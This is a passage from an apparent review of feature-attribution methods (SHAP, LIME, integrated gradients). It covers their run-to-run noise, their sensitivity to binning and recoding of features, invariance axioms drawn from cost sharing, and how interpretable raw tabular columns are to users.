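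One applicant in German Credit was far from borderline, with a 94% predicted probability of being a bad risk. Over the five runs, the attribution of the applicant's existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and its rank from 11th to second. No feature made the top three in more than three runs. A lender who ran SHAP once could have told this applicant to worry about savings, while a second run could have put the loan's size and duration at the top.

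Hwang and colleagues also measured the Euclidean distance between two explanations. By that measure, almost no pair differed by more than the random baseline. The two findings are consistent because many attributions are similar in value. If two features have attributions of 0.050 and 0.048, a change of 0.003 in one of them can reverse their order.

Adding background rows reduces the disagreement between reruns, but slowly. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with a different top three features fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. Using 100 cluster centres of the training data as the background makes reruns agree much more, but their explanations can still differ from the one that uses all the training data. On the same dataset, 78% to 90% of them had a different top three from that explanation.

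The study also retrained the model with a different seed. On the two small datasets, this usually changed the explanations more than new background rows did, but on ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit the background rows had the larger effect. Both kinds of variation matter for interpreting the 2025 sensitivity tests, which used a new model for every binning. The trend towards higher importance with more bins is unlikely to be noise, since it appears in averages over many people. A large shift for one person is harder to interpret without knowing how much age's importance would have changed if training and SHAP had been rerun on the same data.

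However, subtracting the 24% for ACS Income from the 2025 results would be wrong, because that figure is for a neural network, not XGBoost, and it counts changes in the top three instead of how many places age moved. Exact algorithms also exist for tree models, so their explanations need not have noise from sampling groups of features.

The noise floor depends on what changes between runs. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran SHAP and LIME 50 times on each of 50 people from each of four datasets, using the same background data. SHAP gave practically the same numbers every time on two of the datasets, but on the other two the ranges of values overlapped more, mainly for the less important features.

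Conti and colleagues then measured how far down the ranking they could go before two features became hard to tell apart. With a random forest, SHAP did at least as well as LIME for 74% of people on a heart disease dataset and for 96% to 100% on the others. LIME did at least as well as SHAP for 36% on the heart disease dataset and for at most 16% on the others. So SHAP can look very stable with a fixed background but quite unstable when the background changes.

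### One frozen model, six binnings

Patel designed an experiment around the noise floor. Patel trained a random forest of 200 trees on 32,561 people from the UCI Adult dataset, using 12 features to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and then kept the model fixed. The forest received 106 columns after one-hot encoding, but the explainers treated each original feature as one unit, which avoids the errors that come from adding up the attributions of separate columns.

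Patel replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin, using three, five or ten bins of equal width or equal depth, and explained predictions for the same 120 people. Patel ran SHAP three times and LIME five times for each person and binning. To measure how much attributions vary by chance, Patel compared runs with different seeds on the original ages. Between these runs, the attribution of age typically moved by 0.00036 for SHAP and 0.00226 for LIME.

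The table shows the typical change in attribution after binning, divided by the noise floor. A value above 1 means binning moved the attribution more than a rerun did.

| Bins for age | SHAP: change ÷ noise floor | LIME: change ÷ noise floor | People whose predicted class flipped | People with a large SHAP change but no flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 | 1.7% | 73% |
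| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% | 52% |
| 3, equal depth | 17.0 | 1.15 | 1.7% | 90% |
| 5, equal depth | 9.9 | 0.99 | 3.3% | 85% |
| 10, equal depth | 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.8% | 45% |

SHAP's change was 2.4 to 59 times its noise floor across the six binnings. LIME's change exceeded its floor in only two of the six, both with three bins. When Patel expressed each attribution as a share of the person's total, LIME's change exceeded its floor with three equal-width bins but not with three equal-depth ones.

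Binning can affect LIME even when the value is below 1. Patel used the same seed for the original and binned ages, so both LIME runs used the same random variants and much of the random error cancelled out. The noise floor compares runs with different seeds. A value of 0.06 therefore means that binning changed the attributions much less than changing the seed did. Someone who ran LIME once before binning and once after, with different seeds, could not have told the effect of binning from chance.

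The figure of 59 also needs context because SHAP's noise floor was so low. Three equal-width bins typically changed the attribution of age by 0.0215, or about two percentage points of predicted probability. Ten equal-depth bins typically changed it by 0.0009, less than a tenth of a percentage point. Patel could reliably detect a change that small, but an applicant or regulator would be unlikely to care about it.

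Patel's reruns also drew new groups of features but apparently kept the same 40 background rows. We can roughly estimate the effect of redrawing those rows with the invented score from earlier, age divided by 100. If ages have a standard deviation of 14 years, the average age of 40 randomly drawn people has a standard error of 14/√40, or about 2.2 years, and two such averages typically differ by about two years. Redrawing the rows would therefore typically move age's attribution by about 0.02.

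Patel's three equal-width bins moved people's ages by 6.4 years on average, or roughly 0.06 in this score. Ten equal-width bins, each a little over seven years wide, would move them by just under two years, or about 0.02. If the noise floor included new background rows, the change from three bins might be around three times the noise instead of 59 times, and the change from ten bins might be indistinguishable from it. The real forest is more complicated than this score, but the calculation suggests that the ratios in the table apply only to a lender who always uses the same background.

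Predictions changed much less often than attributions. Between one and seven of the 120 people changed class, depending on the binning. Patel also measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner. AUC was 0.9138 with the original ages and never fell below 0.9097 after binning. Yet between 45% and 94% of people kept the same class and had a large change in their SHAP attribution for age. A team that checks only accuracy after binning would therefore miss most of the changes in its explanations.

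A change is "large" here if it is larger than 95% of the changes in SHAP's reruns. That threshold must be roughly 0.001, because just under half of people had changes above it with ten equal-depth bins, where the typical change was 0.0009. Many of the "large" changes are therefore small in practice, especially with ten bins. The result for three equal-width bins is more serious because the typical change was about 20 times the threshold.

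The number used to represent each bin also mattered. With five equal-width bins, Patel replaced each bin's midpoint with the median age of the people in it. SHAP's typical change, as a share of the total attribution, rose from 0.0092 to 0.0122, while LIME's fell from 0.0026 to 0.0005. The bin boundaries were the same in both cases, so a description such as "five equal-width bins" does not fully specify how the lender represented age.

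Rankings were much steadier. Patel compared the order of all 12 features before and after binning using rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same. The median correlation was at least 0.979 under every binning, for both SHAP and LIME. The top three features also stayed the same in the median case, though they may have changed for some people. With three equal-width bins, age itself moved by at least one place for 80% of people under SHAP and 62% under LIME.

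Rerunning LIME changed the order of its attributions more than binning the ages did. Two LIME runs on the original ages had a median rank correlation of 0.944, compared with at least 0.986 between original and binned ages with the same seed. Two SHAP runs on the original ages had a median rank correlation of 0.997.

### Why did SHAP move more than LIME?

SHAP's attributions in this experiment are in units of probability, while LIME's coefficients are slopes per standard deviation. To compare them, Patel converted both to shares of the total attribution. SHAP's typical change was then 3.0 to 14.1 times as large as LIME's, although LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's between runs. Patel offers three explanations for the gap and says the experiment isn't enough to choose between them.

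One possible explanation is the difference in definition noted earlier. A change in the prediction must show up in SHAP's attributions, but LIME's intercept can absorb it. If this explanation is right, people whose predictions changed more should also have larger changes in their SHAP attributions. They did, with a rank correlation between the two changes of 0.42 to 0.76, depending on the binning. For LIME, the correlation was about 0.10.

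LIME may also smooth out the steps that binning creates, because it fits a straight line through them. For example, suppose the score is age divided by 100, ages are spread evenly from 20 to 60, and four bins are represented by 25, 35, 45 and 55. For a 31-year-old, binning nearly halves the Shapley value, from −0.09 to −0.05, because the model now receives 35 instead of 31. But a straight line through all the steps has a slope of 0.0094 per year, only about 6% less than the 0.01 without bins.

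The remaining explanation, that LIME's random variation hides a real effect of similar size, seems the weakest of the three. Noise could hide such an effect from a user who compares two separate runs, but Patel's comparison used the same random variants before and after binning. An effect as large as the noise floor of 0.00226 should therefore have been visible, yet with ten equal-width bins LIME's coefficient typically changed by only 0.0001.

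Patel proposes to test why the changes are small by narrowing LIME's neighbourhood until it fits inside a single bin. If smoothing is the reason, the slope for age should fall towards zero, because the model is flat within a bin. If noise is the reason, narrowing the neighbourhood should not have this effect. The outcome matters to anyone who would choose LIME because it appears less sensitive to binning, since a small change could mean that LIME's straight line is too crude to capture the model's behaviour.

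LIME's usual quality measure, the $R^2$ it reports, would not reveal the problem. This is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that LIME's linear fit reproduces, with variants close to the person weighted more heavily. The median $R^2$ was 0.545 with the original ages and stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 under all six binnings, even when the attribution of age moved by three times its noise floor.

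For these runs, Patel had turned off LIME's own binning, which would otherwise have binned the ages in the "original" data too. With binning on, the default, the median $R^2$ rose to about 0.62. This higher $R^2$ is a poor reason to prefer the binned explanation if the reader wants to know about age in years. The binned explanation describes how the output depends on whether values fall in the person's bins, not how it changes with each additional year. LIME also generates its variants differently when binning is on, so the two scores measure fit on different sets of rows.

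### Reconciling the results on ranks

A shift of 20 places seems hard to reconcile with a rank correlation of 0.979, but part of the difference probably comes from what the researchers ranked. ACS Income, as Hwang and colleagues used it, has only eight features, so no feature could move more than seven places. The shift of 20 therefore implies that they ranked the one-hot columns separately, although they don't state this.

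The number of categories fits this inference. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) introduced the ACS Income task with ten features. It lists nine codes for class of worker, five for marital status, 18 for relationship to others in the household, two for sex and nine for race. With age, education and weekly hours as numbers, that makes up to 46 columns. Hwang and colleagues presumably left out the other two features, occupation and place of birth. If they also used only four categories for race, about 40 columns would remain.

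In a list like this, one feature can push age down several places. If sex becomes more important than age, the columns "male" and "female" may both move above it, and age then drops two places. A fall of three to five places could therefore mean that only two or three features overtook age. Hwang and colleagues (2026) explained whole features instead, noting that one-hot columns split one feature into many parts and complicate an audit.

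Rank correlation also reacts very little when one feature moves a long way. The formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of features in the list and $d_i$ is the number of places that feature $i$ moves. If age falls past four features, it moves four places and each of them moves up by one, so the sum of squares is 16 + 4 = 20. The table applies the formula to a few cases.

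| What happens to age | Length of the list | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| It changes places with its neighbour | 12 | 0.993 |
| It moves past two features | 12 | 0.979 |
| It falls from first to fifth | 12 | 0.930 |
| It falls by 20 places | 46 | 0.974 |

Patel's lowest median rank correlation, 0.979, is the value produced when age moves past two of the other 11 features. A fall of 20 places in a list of 46 columns would give nearly the same value, 0.974. A team that judged its explanations by rank correlation alone could describe both results as stable. The rank of age is more useful to someone who wants to know whether age was a main reason for a refusal.

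The two studies also summarise shifts across people differently. The twenty-place shift is the largest in a big dataset, while Patel's figures are medians over 120 people. Even with the same model and list of features, the largest shift would have been well above the median. The three-to-five-place drops in the 2025 study are more typical, but they cover people for whom age ranked first and so had the most room to fall.

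Retraining may also account for some of the difference. Patel trained a second forest on binned ages and explained its predictions for 60 people. SHAP's typical change, as a share of the total attribution, was 0.0199, about twice the 0.0101 with a frozen forest and five equal-depth bins. LIME's change also roughly doubled, from 0.0033 to 0.0072. This suggests that retraining makes attributions move further, but Patel did not measure how much they would move after retraining on the original ages, so part of the increase could come from having a different forest, regardless of how age is represented.

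The two studies also differ in their data and models. Both predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, but that was a much higher income in 1994 than in 2018, so age may have played a different part. Patel's forest averages 200 trees, while XGBoost adds up trees that correct one another, and the two can react differently when many people are given the same age. The sizes of the attributions are not comparable either. Patel explained probabilities, whereas Hwang and colleagues apparently explained a score centred on zero, since they describe recovering the decision from whether the attributions add up to a positive number. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so their separate contributions remain unknown.

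No study has separated the effect of changing the explanation from the effect of changing the model's input. The 2025 sensitivity tests used a new model for each new representation. In the experiments with a fixed model, binning or merging changed the values the model received. For KernelSHAP, Patel's equivalence result means there are no further effects to separate.

LIME could still have an effect of its own, which a researcher could test for using a model with only a few age thresholds. If the bins meet exactly at those thresholds, and the number representing each bin lies inside it, binning changes none of the model's outputs. If LIME's coefficients still moved by more than its noise floor when it ran on the binned data, the change would have to come from how LIME handles the ages.

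## Can an attribution method be independent of the representation?

An attribution method can be independent of some changes of representation but not all. For example, Shapley values stay the same when each column gets its own one-to-one recoding, but they change when a lender stores surplus instead of debt. A definition of independence therefore has to specify which changes it covers.

Let $\mathcal{T}$ be a class of invertible changes of representation, and let $A_i(f, x, x')$ be the attribution of feature $i$ for the model $f$, the case $x$ and the baseline $x'$. The method is invariant under $\mathcal{T}$ if

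$$A_i\bigl(f \circ T^{-1},\; T(x),\; T(x')\bigr) = A_i(f,\, x,\, x')$$

for every change $T$ in the class and for every model, case, baseline and feature. On the left, the case and the baseline are in the new representation, and the model begins with a step that converts them back, so the predictions are the same on both sides. The equation requires each new column to get the same credit as the old column in its place. The larger the class, the harder this is to satisfy.

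### Bills that should not depend on the units

Economists met this problem when they studied how to divide the cost of a joint service among people who use different amounts of different goods. A customer's share of the bill should not depend on whether the supplier measures water in litres or gallons. *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* (Friedman and Moulin, 1995) includes this requirement as an axiom called scale invariance. *Ordinal cost sharing* (Sprumont, 1998) proposes a stronger axiom, ordinality, which requires the shares to stay the same under essentially every increasing transformation of the scales, including squares and logarithms.

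Sundararajan and Najmi brought these ideas to machine learning. They treat the model's output as the cost and a feature's value as the amount a customer uses. Their version of scale invariance also covers changes of the zero point, as between Celsius and Fahrenheit. They prove that any linear method with this property can be reduced to cost sharing. A method is linear if its attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each. To make the reduction, they shift every feature so that the baseline is zero, reverse signs where necessary, and write the model as the difference between two functions that never fall when a feature rises. Each function then defines an ordinary cost-sharing problem, so theorems from economics apply to attributions.

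### Integrated gradients and a squared column

Two cost-sharing rules correspond to well-known attribution methods. One is the baseline Shapley value, which is marginal SHAP with a single background row. The other is integrated gradients, a common method for neural networks. It moves from the baseline to the case in a straight line and adds up each feature's effect along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

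The derivative measures how fast the output rises with feature $i$ at each point on the line. As with Shapley values, the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Because the method needs derivatives, it does not work on random forests or other collections of trees.

Suppose a model values a plot of land as its area $x_1$ times the price per square metre $x_2$. The units are chosen so that both features equal 1 for this plot, and the baseline is zero for both. On the straight line from the baseline to the plot, both features equal $\alpha$, which runs from 0 to 1. The derivative of the value with respect to area is the price, so the area's credit is $\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = 1/2$, and the price receives the same credit. The baseline Shapley values are also 1/2 each, because neither feature raises the value while the other is zero.

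Now suppose the plot is square and the table records the length of its side, $u_1$, where $x_1 = u_1^2$. The model squares the side before it does anything else, so every valuation stays the same. Integrated gradients now give

$$\int_0^1 2\alpha \cdot \alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac{2}{3} \quad\text{for the side}, \qquad \int_0^1 \alpha^2\,d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{3} \quad\text{for the price.}$$

The baseline Shapley values are still 1/2 each, as they would be after any one-to-one recoding of a single column.

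Integrated gradients change because a straight line in the new coordinates is a curve in the old ones. When the side is half its final length, the area is only a quarter of its final size. Most of the area's growth therefore comes late, when the price is already high, so the area gets more of the credit. If the table stored a number $u_1$ with $x_1 = u_1^k$, that column would get $k/(k+1)$ of the credit. With $k = 9$ the split is 90 to 10, and an analyst could produce any split by choosing $k$, without losing information or changing a prediction.

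*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) shows that differences in attributions between paths depend on mixed partial derivatives, which measure how much one feature's effect depends on another feature. In the land example, this derivative is 1 everywhere, so the shift of 1/6 equals the area between the line and the curve. In a model that adds up a separate term for each feature, the mixed derivatives are zero, and recoding one column doesn't change the attributions.

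Economists knew of this weakness. *Ordinal proportional cost sharing* (Wang and Zhu, 2002) repeats an example of Sprumont's in which a travel cost depends on the distances from two towns. The economists' version of integrated gradients gives the towns shares of 5/3 and 4/3 when the inputs are distances, but 3/2 each when the inputs are travel times, although the total cost is the same.

### Why not always use Shapley values?

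Integrated gradients have an advantage over the baseline Shapley value when the model adds columns together. Sundararajan and Najmi compare the two methods on the cube of $x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1 = 5$, $x_2 = 1$ and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients divide the output of 216 in proportion to the feature values, giving 180 and 36. The baseline Shapley values are 170 and 46.

If the columns represent two debts and the lender records the debt of 5 as separate debts of 2 and 3, integrated gradients attributes 72 and 108 to the two parts. These still add up to 180, and the other debt's attribution stays at 36. The Shapley values for the two parts add up to 176, and the other debt's Shapley value drops from 46 to 40.

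| Change of representation | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| New unit or zero point | unchanged | unchanged |
| Square or logarithm of one column | can change | unchanged |
| One amount split into parts that the model adds up | total unchanged | total can change |
| Debt replaced by surplus | can change | can change |

Sundararajan and Najmi also describe how Shapley values are related to integrated gradients. They divide each feature's change from baseline to case into many equal steps and treat every step as a player. As the steps get smaller, the Shapley values for a smooth model approach integrated gradients. This explains why further splitting doesn't affect integrated gradients, but describing a plot by its area instead of its side can, since equal steps in side are not equal steps in area.

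According to Wang and Zhu, no linear method that gives unused features zero credit can combine ordinality with proportional shares for columns that the model simply adds up. *Simple random order methods to share costs* (2003) describes the methods that remain if we require ordinality. They average a feature's contribution over the orders in which features can join, as the Shapley value does, but may weight those orders unequally.

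Giving up linearity makes the combination possible. Sprumont found such a method for two participants, and Wang and Zhu extended it to any number under certain conditions. The method rescales each column so that the output rises at a constant rate of 1 in every column along the line to the case. It then divides the output in proportion to the rescaled values. In the travel example, it gives each town 3/2 whether the columns hold distances or times. But the attributions for an average of several models would no longer be the average of the models' attributions. The method also fails if a feature has no effect, because no rescaling can turn a rate of zero into 1. Many features in large tables have almost no effect on a given prediction, so this is a serious obstacle for machine learning.

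### Testing with shifted images and symmetries

The definition of invariance applies when users convert the baseline along with the case. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested what happens when users don't. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the network's first layer to compensate. The original and adjusted networks had the same weights and gave the same output for every digit.

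Raw gradients passed the test, but gradients multiplied by the pixel values failed. Integrated gradients failed with a baseline of zero, which means black in the original coding and white in the shifted one. They passed with a baseline of the darkest pixel value in the data, which is black in both codings. When Kindermans and colleagues added a fixed chequered pattern to every image, integrated gradients failed with this baseline too. The researchers could also calculate a shift that made a drawing of a cat appear in the explanation of a digit.

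Kindermans and colleagues conclude that whether integrated gradients pass depends on both the baseline and the kind of shift. If the baseline always shifts with the images, integrated gradients pass all of these tests, because the difference $x - x'$ and the network's outputs stay the same. The results are one more reason to distrust a default baseline of zero. In the squared column, integrated gradients change even with the right baseline, so their dependence on the representation is not only due to the choice of baseline.

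Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, consider changes that a model ignores without any conversion step. If a heart monitor's model gives the same output when the whole recording moves along in time, the highlighted part of the recording should move with it. They score an explanation $e$ by

$$\text{Equiv}(e, x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \cos\bigl(e(gx),\; g\,e(x)\bigr)$$

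where $G$ is a finite set of symmetries, such as shifts in time, and the cosine is 1 if the two explanations point in the same direction. They prove that popular methods get a perfect score if the symmetries only rearrange the features and leave the baseline unchanged. In experiments on heartbeats, molecules, 3D shapes, film reviews and pictures of clothes, methods with random baselines were among those that fell short.

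The guarantee is also fragile. When a model was only approximately symmetric, applying the symmetries hardly changed its predictions but often changed its explanations. Crabbé and van der Schaar exclude tabular data because its columns lack the necessary structure. Swapping age and income, for example, produces nonsense. Most tables have few symmetries, although a model for joint loan applications might give the same prediction whichever applicant is listed first.

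### Explaining in a chosen basis

People who work with sound and medical signals have mostly stopped looking for a neutral representation and instead choose one to suit the question. A recording reaches the model as thousands of values over time, and no single value means much to a reader. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) adds two layers in front of the model. The first converts the recording into frequencies and the second converts it back, so the predictions stay the same and the attribution method can assign credit to the frequencies.

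One test used a network that identified a speaker's sex from spoken digits with 92% accuracy. When the credit was assigned to points in time, it was spread fairly evenly across the loud parts of the recording. Assigned to frequencies, it was concentrated between 180 and 200 Hz, a pitch typical of female voices, and at multiples of that pitch. The total credit was the same in both versions. An earlier method, *timeXplain* (2020), replaces bands of frequencies with the same bands from another recording and measures the effect.

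*Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025) extends integrated gradients to any invertible, differentiable transform. The paper applies the method to a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. One estimate was off by less than one beat per minute, and the method attributed it to the wearer's heart rate and twice that frequency. Another was off by 27 beats per minute, and the method attributed it to frequencies unrelated to the heart, which points to interference such as movement.

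Removing the top 3% of frequencies changed the estimated heart rate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 10 for the top 3% of time points. A regular heartbeat takes up only a few frequencies but occurs throughout the recording, so removing 3% of the frequencies can remove the whole heartbeat, while removing 3% of the time points leaves most of it. The larger change therefore doesn't show that frequencies are the model's true features. The best basis also varied with the task. On one collection of spoken digits, the best basis for identifying the digit differed from the best one for identifying the speaker's gender. Kechris and colleagues warn that clean-looking maps are not evidence of a well-chosen basis, because a poorly chosen one produces them too.

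### What if every change is allowed?

Ideally, an attribution method would be invariant under every invertible change of columns. But no such method can also give zero credit to unused columns and produce attributions that add up to the output minus the baseline's output. The lender's score of income minus debt shows this. The applicant has an income of 50 and a debt of 30, and the baseline is the average income of 40 and the average debt of 10. The score is 20 for the applicant and 30 for the baseline, so the attributions must add up to −10.

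| New columns | What the model returns | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, surplus | the second column | 0 | −10 |
| surplus, debt | the first column | −10 | 0 |

Each pair of columns is an invertible recoding of income and debt. The model uses only the surplus in each pair, so the surplus must get all the attribution. Invariance requires income, the first original column, to have the same attribution as the first column in each row, so income's attribution would have to be both 0 and −10, which is impossible.

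The same argument works for almost any model, because one can usually make the output a column. For the plot of land, the new columns could be value and price, or area and value, as long as area and price are not zero. For a table with finitely many distinct rows, one column can hold the decision and another a code for the rest of the information in the row. The model's output then depends only on the decision column.

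One could drop the requirement that each new column match an old one and report only what is the same in all representations. For the applicant, that is the total of −10, the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's. Anyone can calculate this by subtracting one score from the other, so a completely invariant attribution method would add no information.

### Who decides which changes count?

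Allowing only one-column recodings avoids the contradiction, because no such recoding can combine income and debt into a surplus. The Shapley value is invariant under these recodings. But the restriction assumes that income and debt were the right columns, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer them. The reason has to come from the person who designed the table, who may have chosen the columns for storage or billing.

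Allowing only linear changes of representation doesn't help, since the surplus is a linear combination of income and debt. Banning columns designed with the model in mind would exclude the model's own output, which seems like cheating to use as a feature, but it could still allow the surplus. A lender may record the surplus for ordinary reasons, and a model trained years later may depend on it alone.

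Another option is to treat fixed groups of columns as single players, so that changing how features are represented within a group doesn't change the attributions. But if all the columns form one group, the method is completely invariant and again gives only the total.

The most convincing restriction defines the players as actions people can take rather than as columns. Raising income while leaving debt alone is the same action in every table. If the table contains income and surplus, the action raises both columns by the same amount. When the two players are this action and raising debt while leaving income alone, the applicant's attributions are +10 and −20, whichever columns the lender stores. In a related result, *Infinitesimal Causality* (2026) finds that a property of how interventions combine stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates if the interventions are converted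 too, though the sizes of some effects still depend on the chosen scale.

Somebody must still justify the list of actions, but applicants and regulators can argue about it in terms they understand. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest something similar for baselines. If the baseline uses the applicant's own age, age gets no credit, and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) uses a graph of which features influence which others to determine the path from baseline to case. A different graph is meant to give different attributions. The graph may be wrong, but it describes the world and so can be checked against evidence, unlike a preference between debt and surplus.

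Few other proposals from 2025 and 2026 deal directly with the choice of representation. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) converts dependent features into independent ones before measuring their importance, and acknowledges that the result depends on the conversion. *VARSHAP* (2025) starts from a different kind of invariance, requiring that attributions stay the same when a constant is added to all of the model's outputs. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) uses a path from a generative model instead of a straight line.

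*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) also replaces the straight line, in this case with a shortest path whose length depends on the model's derivatives. This can leave the attribution undetermined, even though it seems to avoid depending on the columns' units. For a model with one output, if length means the total change in that output, the land example has many shortest paths. The output rises steadily from 0 to 1 along both the line and the curve, so both have length 1, and the rule doesn't determine whether the split is 1/2 and 1/2 or 2/3 and 1/3.

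### Reporting a range

A lender who cannot defend one representation may be able to defend a short list. It could then calculate the attributions in each and report the lowest and highest value for every feature. This would need only one run of the explainer per representation, though it doesn't seem to be an established method yet. For the same applicant, the results might be:

| Columns | Income | Other column |
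|---|---|---|
| income and debt | +10 | −20 |
| income and the amount by which debt exceeds 40% of income | +6 | −16 |
| income and surplus | 0 | −10 |

Income's attribution ranges from 0 to +10, so income did not count against the applicant in any of the listed representations. No single attribution could support that conclusion. If the list also includes debt minus twice income, the range becomes −10 to +10 and the conclusion no longer holds. If it includes every multiple of income, the range has no limits. The range is therefore only as reliable as the reasons for choosing the representations on the list, and a lender who chooses them after seeing the attributions can make the range as wide or as narrow as it likes.

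The values in the range measure different effects, so the range is not a margin of error either. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) makes the same point about two baselines that gave very different importance maps for the same network, arguing that neither is wrong because they address different questions. Here, +10 is the effect of the applicant's income with debt held fixed, and 0 is its effect with surplus held fixed. The average of the three values for income, about +5.3, measures neither effect. Crabbé and van der Schaar make explanations invariant by averaging them over a model's symmetries, which are a reason to weight every version equally, but we have no comparable reason to give debt and surplus equal weight.

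The other column in the table has no range because debt, excess debt and surplus are different features. But in all three representations, that column contains the main reason for the applicant's low score. A lender who reported only the features common to every representation would leave that reason out.

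## Are raw tabular features interpretable?

A lender who wants a representation that needs no justification will probably start with the raw table, which has one column for each question on the form, such as age in years or income in dollars. Many researchers treat such columns as interpretable without arguing for it. Sokol and Flach write that tables "may not require an IR [interpretable representation] to become explainable" if the columns are "human-comprehensible from the outset". In an earlier paper, *LIMEtree* (2020), they omit this condition and refer to "inherently interpretable raw features such as height or weight". *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) describes linear regression as starting from variables whose concrete interpretation is "a given".

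In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Researchers still classify models this way, for example in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026). Because each input must be interpretable, even a simple linear model isn't decomposable if its columns are anonymous or heavily engineered. But a column isn't necessarily interpretable just because it is raw. Lipton comes close to assuming that it is, calling the raw or lightly processed inputs of neural networks "intuitively meaningful".

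Few researchers have tested the assumption that raw tabular features are interpretable. Zytek and colleagues (2022) reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features. Only 30 offered even a brief definition or measure, and seven of those defined interpretable features as ones that people had selected or engineered, or something similar. Just one of the 106 ran a user study to measure how interpretable features were.

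The assumption that raw tabular features are interpretable combines three claims: readers understand a column's name, they interpret its values the way the model uses them, and the column is the right unit for attribution. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a column with a clear name can still be the wrong unit for attribution.

### Do people understand the names?

*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) describes a trial run in which 80 computer science students tried to predict a model's output for diabetes patients. The students had so much trouble with the medical column names that some searched online or guessed. They also found it hard to remember numerical thresholds, which varied from patient to patient. For the main study, the researchers switched to the UCI Adult census data, whose columns are more familiar and mostly categorical.

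For *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026), Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues asked members of the public to rate how well they understood the columns of two datasets, with about 30 ratings per column. Average scores ranged from 3.5 to 4.5 out of 5 for a telecoms company's customer records and from 2.9 to 4.0 for medical measurements. Most people therefore said they understood most columns fairly well, though some may have overestimated their understanding or wanted to look good. "Hearing (right)" scored comparatively low despite its plain wording, perhaps because people did not know what the values measured.

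Rossberg and colleagues then trained two random forests on each dataset. One used the five most informative columns, and the other used five columns that were both informative and well understood. For the medical data, the second forest had age and weight in place of a liver enzyme and serum creatinine. The two forests were about equally accurate on both datasets, although on the medical data their balanced accuracy was about 76%, against 83% for a forest with all 24 columns.

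People who saw the two forests' explanations side by side chose the one with better-understood columns in 185 of 300 telecoms comparisons and 200 of 300 medical ones. When other participants rated the explanations one at a time, on a scale from 10 to 50, the average scores differed by only 1.03 points for telecoms and 0.08 for medical, and neither difference was statistically significant. The study asked people which explanation they felt they understood better but didn't test their understanding. Even so, some raw columns are easier to understand than others, and the preference cannot have been for raw columns over engineered ones, because both forests used raw columns.

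The Pyreal user study comes closer to comparing forms of features. Zytek and colleagues showed 94 people SHAP charts for two models, one predicting house prices and the other predicting whether students would pass a course. Each person saw five charts showing one model's features as the model received them, and five showing the other model's features converted for human readers. They rated the usefulness of each chart from 1 to 5.

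| Participants | Model's features | Converted features |
|---|---|---|
| Little data experience, none in real estate (28 people) | 2.40 | 3.06 |
| More data experience, none in real estate (36 people) | 3.01 | 2.73 |
| Worked in real estate (30 people, house prices only) | 2.72 | 2.88 |

Among those with little data experience, 23 people explained why they found the charts with the model's features less useful, and 21 of them mentioned trouble with the features or their values. One asked what "-0.58 bedrooms" meant. With the converted features, people were more likely to question the model itself, for example by objecting that income influenced the predicted price too much.

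Some of this supports raw columns, since turning −0.58 back into a number of bedrooms only undoes a rescaling. But latitude and longitude are also raw columns in the housing data, and one participant found it strange to see them separately. The converted charts replaced them with the neighbourhood, an engineered feature. Because the charts made both kinds of change at once, their effects can't be separated in the ratings.

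### Can a clear name mislead?

Each row of data in the Pyreal study describes a whole block, as the study's instructions explained. Even so, one real-estate professional took "number of households" to mean the households in a single home, and another could not understand how there could be 190 bedrooms, though both knew what the words meant.

In the child-welfare project described in Zytek and colleagues' 2022 paper, social workers used a model with over 400 features to help them decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. One explanation showed that missing dates of birth for two parents had greatly lowered the predicted risk, and an expert could not imagine how that would protect a child. The feature's name is easy to read, but it does not explain why missing dates should go with lower risk. Zytek and colleagues found that most of the confusion and distrust came from the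 features, not from the model or the type of explanation.

Lipton discusses a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. Doctors consider asthma a reason to worry about a pneumonia patient, but the patients with asthma in the training data had received more aggressive treatment and so were less likely to die. A feature attribution showing that asthma lowered the predicted risk would be correct about the model. A hospital could endanger these patients if it took the attribution as a fact about the disease and treated them less urgently.

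A value can also lose part of its meaning before it enters the table. The census data that Hwang and colleagues used has eight race categories and a blank. One of the eight is for people of mixed race, and it does not record which races they identify with. Analysts often merge the smaller categories into "other", but even the unmerged column reflects someone's decision about how to divide people up. Such decisions can greatly affect explanations, since one merger nearly removed race from them.

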